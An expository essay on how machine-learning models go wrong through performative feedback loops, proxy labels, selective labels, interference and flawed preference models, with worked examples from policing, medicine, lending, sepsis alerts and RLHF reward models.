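Unlike a hurricane's path, traffic depends on the forecast. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would alter the activity it described. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for at least one p, and that forecast is correct even after everyone has read it.

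Machine learning long ignored this exchange. The usual definition of risk has one distribution D for all models. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. The hidden assumption is then

D(θ) = D(θ′) for all θ and θ′

When a model's predictions affect what it predicts, the data shift after release, and the shift can look just like drift from outside causes. Outside drift would have happened in the same way with another model in use, or with none. The search-engine changes that caused errors in Google Flu Trends did not depend on its estimates, whereas Zillow's own resales added to the fall in markups that hurt the company.

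Retraining can correct for slow drift in the data when the cause is outside the model. If the model itself causes the shift, retraining fits the new model to data that the old one shifted, and deploying the new model shifts the data again.

### Retraining in a loop

Suppose a video site predicts how many thousand views a new video will get, and promotes it accordingly. Without promotion such a video gets μ thousand views, and each thousand in the forecast brings another ε thousand. The site retrains by setting its next forecast to the average it has just observed:

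θ′ = μ + εθ

With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 10, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round of retraining halves the remaining gap to 20, where the forecasts settle and predicting 20,000 views leads to 20,000 views. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts go from 0 to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing until the site runs out of viewers. The equation still has a solution, −50, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

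The effect can also be negative, as with the clear road. At ε = −0.5 the forecasts alternate above and below 6.7 as they converge to it, while at ε = −1.2 the swings get wider.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version. They call D(θ) the distribution map and study a developer who repeatedly finds the best model for the data that the last one produced. Retraining converges to a single model if

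ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by how far probability must be shifted to turn the old distribution into the new one. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the best parameters are sharply defined. Each round multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. For the video site, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that the effect has an absolute value below 1.

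If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever its predicted congestion is at least ½, and otherwise fill it. Retraining then makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is correct, and the continuity argument that would guarantee a correct one does not apply because the drivers' response jumps at ½.

The theorem does not directly cover large neural networks, whose loss is not usually curved in the required way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Other researchers extended the idea to generative models trained partly on their own output and proved that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

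### Stable and optimal models

A model at which retraining settles is performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data it produces. This does not make it the best model to release. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, recast here as lending with invented numbers. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default. Borrowers with a higher predicted risk pay more interest, so raising the prediction by 10 percentage points raises the default rate by 3. The model has one parameter, which moves the two groups' predictions away from 50% by the same amount in opposite directions.

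| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk in the riskier group | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual default rate in that group | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Average squared error after release | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions are right on average. The optimal model exaggerates, which pushes the groups apart and makes defaults easier to predict. It is optimal only for the bank's prediction error, and it leaves borrowers in the riskier group worse off. Retraining would not find the optimal model, because its error on the data that the stable model produces is 0.241, higher than the stable model's.

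Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current conditions, from steering, which means moving people towards conditions that suit the model. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. They measure a firm's ability to steer by its performative power, the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. This power depends on the firm's reach, so a traffic app with millions of users has more of it than a small competitor.

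For weak effects, the difference between stable and optimal models hardly matters, since Perdomo and colleagues also proved that they lie within a distance proportional to ε of each other. For stronger effects, it can matter greatly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest performative risk. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can also have the highest possible performative risk while passing a demanding test of calibration (the agreement between predicted and actual rates) on the outcomes it causes.

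Finding an optimal model is difficult because developers see D(θ), the data distribution a model induces, only after they release the model. They can try several models on the public or assume something about how people will respond. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most research still aims for stability, since optimality requires much stricter conditions. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the available data are misleading.

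Developers can sometimes estimate the effect of predictions from past data if they recorded each prediction. But if a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, and its output varies smoothly with them, developers may not be able to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the inputs. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this but makes some of them worse.

### Two districts with equal crime

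Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and sent patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when the crimes that patrols find become the data for the next prediction.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes in district A and 40 in district B. If the only patrol always went to the district with more records, B would never gain another record. Ensign and colleagues use a less extreme rule, under which the chance of patrolling a district equals its share of the records. The patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and each crime it finds adds one record for that district.

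District A therefore gains 60% of the new records on average. After 1,000 more crimes, the expected totals are 660 and 440, and the gap has grown from 20 to 220. A's share eventually settles at a random value, with a 95% chance of falling between about 50% and 70%. If the districts had started with one record each, every final share from 0% to 100% would be equally likely. In both cases, the police never discover that the districts are the same.

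If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If records never expire and the districts start with equal numbers of them, a rough calculation that ignores chance shows that the second district would need over 30 billion times its original number of records to hold 90% of the total. Discarding old records makes the process much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated it using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, with each record having a 1% chance of expiring every day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier of two districts was getting nearly all the patrols, although it had only 56.7% of the crime.

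Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where police patrol. If these reports are accurate and count as much as crimes found on patrol, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is only three percentage points too many. The error disappears if both districts have the same amount of crime.

The paper also proposes a correction for the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the police leave 90% of the crimes found there, and 10% of those found in B, out of the training data. The effect is similar to reweighting, and in the model the shares then converge to their true values. But the correction assumes that a patrol's chance of finding a crime reflects how much crime there is, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

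### Evidence from police data

The best-known evidence comes from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, to drug crimes recorded by the Oakland police. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey-based estimates of drug use were similar for both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions became increasingly concentrated in the same places. The study did not use predictions that any police force had received, as The Markup (2021) points out.

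Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most such software uses public reports of crimes such as burglary and car theft, not drug arrests. They analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the marked areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

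Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the experiment's design is a bigger limitation. It compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had their own biases. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same divisions, so any effect of patrols on the crime records would have carried over between them. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence about arrests on a given day, but little about a feedback loop that builds up over months.

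*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) came closer to measuring the loop itself. In November 2019, PredPol began using more types of crime to choose patrol areas in a large US jurisdiction. It kept calculating areas the old way but stopped sending them to the police, which gave Jabri a comparison group. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, and the effects on some kinds of arrest fell disproportionately on Black people.

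Patrols can raise or lower an area's recorded crime, depending on the offence. If they deter burglary, fewer burglaries are recorded there, and later patrols tend to go elsewhere. If they uncover traffic offences, more offences are recorded there, and the area gets more patrols. A department could avoid much of the second effect by excluding from its prediction data offences that mostly come to light when an officer is present.

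Abandoning the software would not necessarily end the loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback in traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive methods were fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster. In some versions, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods. The mechanism is well established in theory, but none of these studies followed a runaway loop in a real police department.

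### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then affects whether the predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still appear to work well. In its main example, radiotherapy has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, but they also respond better to radiotherapy.

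Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 60% of the slow group still survive, but only 20% of the fast group do. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. Under the new policy, only the slow group receives treatment, and 100 more patients die within six months.

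The model's AUC for ranking survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look less accurate. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have heart attacks. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give those patients a drug that halves their risk. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug worked, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

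Checking calibration helps only partly. It would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival in a group where 20% survive. But the heart-attack model would fail the same check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes have made no difference to outcomes. A calibration failure can therefore mean that the model has helped patients or harmed them.

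These results are mathematical and assume a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, harmful models with a steady or rising AUC occurred without extreme treatment effects, but this does not show how common such models are in hospitals.

Intensive care provides plausible cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that excludes patients from a scarce form of life support if their predicted survival is below 10%. Their survival may worsen without it, and the hospital will not notice if better equipment would now save them. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss a starker case, in which doctors withdraw life support from every coma patient with a poor prognosis. Those patients die, so every such prognosis appears correct, including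 any that were wrong.

Good accuracy after release is therefore not evidence of benefit. Monitoring plans have to cover treatments and patient outcomes, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European medical regulators focused mainly on predictive performance. They recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors can use the model, then compare outcomes for those doctors' patients with outcomes for the other doctors' patients.

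### When treating one person affects another

Even a randomised trial can mislead if treating one participant changes another's outcome, which statisticians call interference. If doctors who use a model share intensive-care beds with doctors who don't, one group's patients may do better by taking beds from the other's. The usual analysis assumes there is no interference, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption.

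Online marketplaces face the problem constantly, because customers compete for the same goods. Suppose a site has 90 rooms for a given night and 200 visitors, 40% of whom try to book. All 80 succeed. A new page design raises that share to 60%. If everyone saw the new design, 120 people would try and 90 would succeed, so the design's true effect is 10 extra bookings.

The site tests the design on half its visitors. In the test group 60 people try to book, and in the control group 40 do, so 100 people compete for 90 rooms. If each has an equal chance, the test group gets 54 rooms and the control group 36. The difference is 18 bookings per 100 visitors, which suggests that a full launch would bring 36 extra bookings, more than three times the true number. Test customers take some of their rooms from control customers, so the comparison counts those rooms twice, as a gain for one group and a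 loss for the other.

Errors in real experiments have also been large. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) describes an email marketing experiment on eBay in which the simple comparison made the effect look about twice as large as it was. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports two tests on Airbnb that compared randomising individual listings with randomising clusters of listings. In the test that raised guests' fees, interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect. The other test's result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

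Randomising clusters, such as groups of similar listings, reduces the bias but does not remove it, because most competition, though not all, takes place within a cluster. It also leaves fewer independent units, so the estimate is less precise. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) notes that platforms still commonly randomise individual customers or listings, although the bias can be as large as the effect they want to measure.

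## Labels and samples that stand for something else

Online marketplaces can at least count what they care about, because every booking leaves a record. Many developers cannot. They train on a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they want, called a proxy label, and on whichever cases happened to receive one. Let Y* be the quantity wanted, Y the recorded label, and S = 1 if a case entered the dataset. A held-out test estimates

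E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1]

but the people who rely on the system need to know

E[ℓ(f(X), Y*)]

over all the cases it will decide. Using the first number for the second requires two assumptions. The label must measure the quantity wanted, at least closely enough for the decision, and the recorded cases must represent the cases to be decided. Holding out examples cannot reveal a breach of either, because the test data have the same defect. If a taster who likes sour fruit graded all the mangoes, that taster also graded the test mangoes, and a model that picks sour ones will get an excellent score.

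### Health costs as a measure of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, its scores and patients' later medical records. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

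The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, excluding race. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

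Both findings can be true because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the reason, an accurate forecast of costs makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

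To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
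| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared these models on held-out costs would have chosen the first, which was the worst of the three at finding illness.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to an index that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The study also reports a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this figure measures the disparity rather than the effect of retraining. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally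 ill.

Cost was an understandable choice, because the programme exists partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. A count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for health, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients find it harder to see a doctor, the true gap in health may be larger than the measured one. Neither label measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most.

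### A model that treated asthma as protective

Even a label as definite as death can measure the wrong thing. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of pneumonia patients in general.

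The hospital needed to know which patients would die if sent home, but the label recorded which patients had died after the usual care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die after intensive care. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk for them, which matches the death rate in a held-out test set because the asthmatic patients there also went to intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, the death rate among asthmatic patients rises from 5% to 20%.

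The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have corrected the asthma error in a network, for example by removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma rule but had a visible weight that they could change.

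Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw any of these effects, but the correct value has to come from medical knowledge, because the uncorrected model would score better on the held-out data.

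### Tests that nobody ordered

When records have missing entries, it may be unclear what the recorded cases represent. Statisticians distinguish three situations, using terms that go back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to any of the data, as when a laboratory drops a tray of blood samples.
- They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things that are in the records, such as age.
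- They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose recorded data are the same.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a high level of urea in the blood, a possible sign of kidney damage. If someone drops a tray of blood samples and the losses are random, about 20% of the remaining results will still be high. The high levels occur in 140 of the 400 patients over 65 and 60 of the 600 younger ones. If the hospital tests every older patient but only a random quarter of the younger ones, about 155 of the 550 results will be high, or 28%. An analyst can correct this by counting each younger patient's result four times, which brings the estimate back to about 20%.

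Finally, suppose that doctors order the test for patients who look ill, and nobody records how ill they look. They test 80% of the patients with a high level and 20% of the others, which gives 320 results, half of them high. The hospital can't work out from its records how to weight these results. It also can't tell which of the last two situations applies, because the evidence would be in the missing values. To find out, it would have to test some of the patients whom doctors did not test.

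In the pneumonia data, most patients had a urea level of 0, which meant that nobody had done the test or that someone had assumed the result was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for these patients. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a 0, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that staff apparently considered normal. A missing test can improve a prediction because it reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is fairly well. It stops helping if the hospital starts testing everyone, or if staff use the model to decide whom to test.

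### Outcomes for people who were turned down

In lending and bail decisions, the label itself is often missing. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes it as an outcome Yᵢ that is 0 or 1 if the decision Dᵢ is 1, and unobserved otherwise.

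In an invented example, a thousand people with identical application forms ask for a loan. Loan officers interview them and form impressions that they don't record in the database. Six hundred are good prospects, of whom 5% would default, and 400 are poor prospects, of whom 30% would.

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Defaults if the bank approved everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
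| Good prospects | 600 | 540 | 27 | 30 |
| Poor prospects | 400 | 80 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 51 (8.2%) | 150 (15%) |

A model trained on the approved loans predicts a default rate of 8.2% for anyone with this form, and a held-out test on other approved loans confirms the figure. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model and lends to everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, it approves all 1,000 applicants and 15% of them default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research finding this effect in real data, where tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for the full population of applicants.

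The model would be fine if the officers stayed and it scored only the people they had approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that one common approach treats the labelled cases as the whole population of interest. Lenders also use "reject inference", which fills in outcomes for rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from approved ones. In its simplest form, this assumes that approved and rejected applicants who gave the same answers on the application form are equally risky. In the example, 26% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, more than three times the rate for the approved.

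De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, for example, there are no outcomes to reweight. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method as treating a case as a bad outcome if several decision-makers would all reject it. These labels are correct only if the experts are right, and a prejudice they all share would be recorded as fact.

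Differences between judges provide better evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) relied on courts assigning bail cases to judges almost at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 7 fail to return, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 fail to return. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 20 extra defendants account for 8 failures, a rate of 40%. The comparison therefore estimates the failure rate for defendants whom only the strict judge would jail, but not for the 10 whom both would jail.

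A bank can more simply approve a few rejected applicants at random. If it approved 38 of the 380 in the example, it could expect about 10 more defaults. Counting each of these 38 people ten times would bring its estimate close to the true 15%. Courts can hardly use this method, because they would have to release defendants just to collect data.

The two assumptions can also fail together, as in bail decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that courts often use re-arrest as the label, which is only a proxy for committing a crime and depends partly on where the police patrol. Courts also observe re-arrest only for the defendants they released.

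### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. No single measurement in a patient's record defines it, so every sepsis model depends on a proxy for it. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that alerts staff to patients at risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but still missed two thirds of those with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). At these rates, about 180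 of every 1,000 patients would have alerts, and only about 23 of those 180 would have sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had presented the same figure, about 7% of the sepsis cases, as a weakness. The objection about thresholds partly answers the criticism of the number of alerts, but not the criticism of the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

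Much of the dispute was about the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect sepsis. A later study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

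Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own figures, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one. False alarms remain common, and when the researchers evaluated each prediction separately, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

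The new label can also miss cases, because it counts a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case and the model caught it, the study would record a false alarm. The alerts were live during the study, so they could have prompted the orders that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

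In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They then compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
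| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of label alone therefore moved the AUC by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst hospitals in the four-system study. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, which is an improvement on the first version. It fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The model's precision rose in that analysis, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, and losing clues from doctors may not explain the whole fall. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts save lives.

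### Preferences as measurements

Chatbot developers want answers that people value, but they can't measure this directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters instead compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers treat these choices as measurements, train a reward model to infer a score for each answer from them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

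The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. If u(a) is the score of answer a, then

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The odds of preferring a to b are therefore e^(u(a) − u(b)), which builds in three assumptions:

1. A single number captures everything that matters about an answer, so an answer cannot be better in one respect and worse in another in a way that affects some comparisons more than others.
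2. The probability does not depend on who is rating, or on when or under what instructions.
3. Preferences are transitive, in a strict numerical sense. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so a must beat c with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

A group of raters can break the third assumption even if each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

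Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these customers are 80% of users and each loses 1 unit of value from a mention of the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units on average, but 80% of raters choose the answer without it, and the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

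A better formula could not solve this problem, because a choice between two answers records which one a person prefers but not how strongly. If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from such comparisons alone. They also warn against assuming that averages are always better, since averaging gives extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

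They prove that the reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons. Answer B loses to A 60% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% overall and gets the top score. If C had not been in the data, A would have won. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the first group pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would get the top score.

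In 2025 the computer scientists Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved that when users' preferences differ, standard preference training can in the worst case produce a model whose average value to them is far below the best achievable. Their result gives little information about typical raters, however.

Bradley–Terry can rank answers correctly even when its formula is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores put answers in the same order as their average value if the disagreements behave like noise, with the same spread for every answer and no connection between answers. Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argued in 2025 that a reward model needs only to get the order right, so the exact formula matters little. This is a good defence when the model is used to choose the best of several answers. It is weaker for RLHF, where developers usually balance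 the score against staying close to the original chatbot, so the size of the difference between scores also matters.

The defence works best when raters mostly want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, such as when they judge which of two summaries is accurate. It fails for the Pell Grant, where raters' preferences differ by income and the disagreement concerns one kind of answer. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would not distinguish these situations. In the Pell Grant example, the model correctly predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the answer without the grant.

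Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With one version of their method, differences between the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A low figure is a sign that hidden context matters, but developers can't tell from it what that context is. To find out, they need to record who made each choice and what instructions they had, and then compare the scores that different groups would produce.

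## Categories, causes and dependencies built into the model

A reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent the separate preferences of two groups of users who want different things, however many comparisons it learns from. Every model has limits of this kind, because training adjusts only what the designers have not fixed. They decide in advance which kinds of object exist in the model, how those objects move, which variables influence which, and what form a relation can take.

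The simplest case is an assumption about the shape of the relationship between an input and the outcome. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with temperatures of 35, 37 and 39 °C, and that 20%, 5% and 20% of them die. A model that can only fit a straight line relating temperature to risk will predict 15% for everyone, because the best-fitting line is flat. More patients with the same pattern would not change that. An analyst who plotted the model's errors against temperature would see the problem, and could fix it by letting the model fit a curve.

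### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes, a method behind many early spam filters, has a stronger assumption built in. It treats the features x₁, …, xₖ as independent once the class y is known:

P(x₁, …, xₖ | y) = P(x₁ | y) · … · P(xₖ | y)

The assumption greatly reduces the data needed. With 30 yes-or-no features, a full table of combinations has over a billion probabilities to estimate for each class, while naive Bayes has 30.

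To classify a patient, the method starts with the odds of disease and multiplies them by a factor for each sign. The factor is how many times as common the sign is among ill patients as among well ones. If 1% of patients have the disease, the odds are 1 to 99. If fever is ten times as common among the ill, a patient's fever raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

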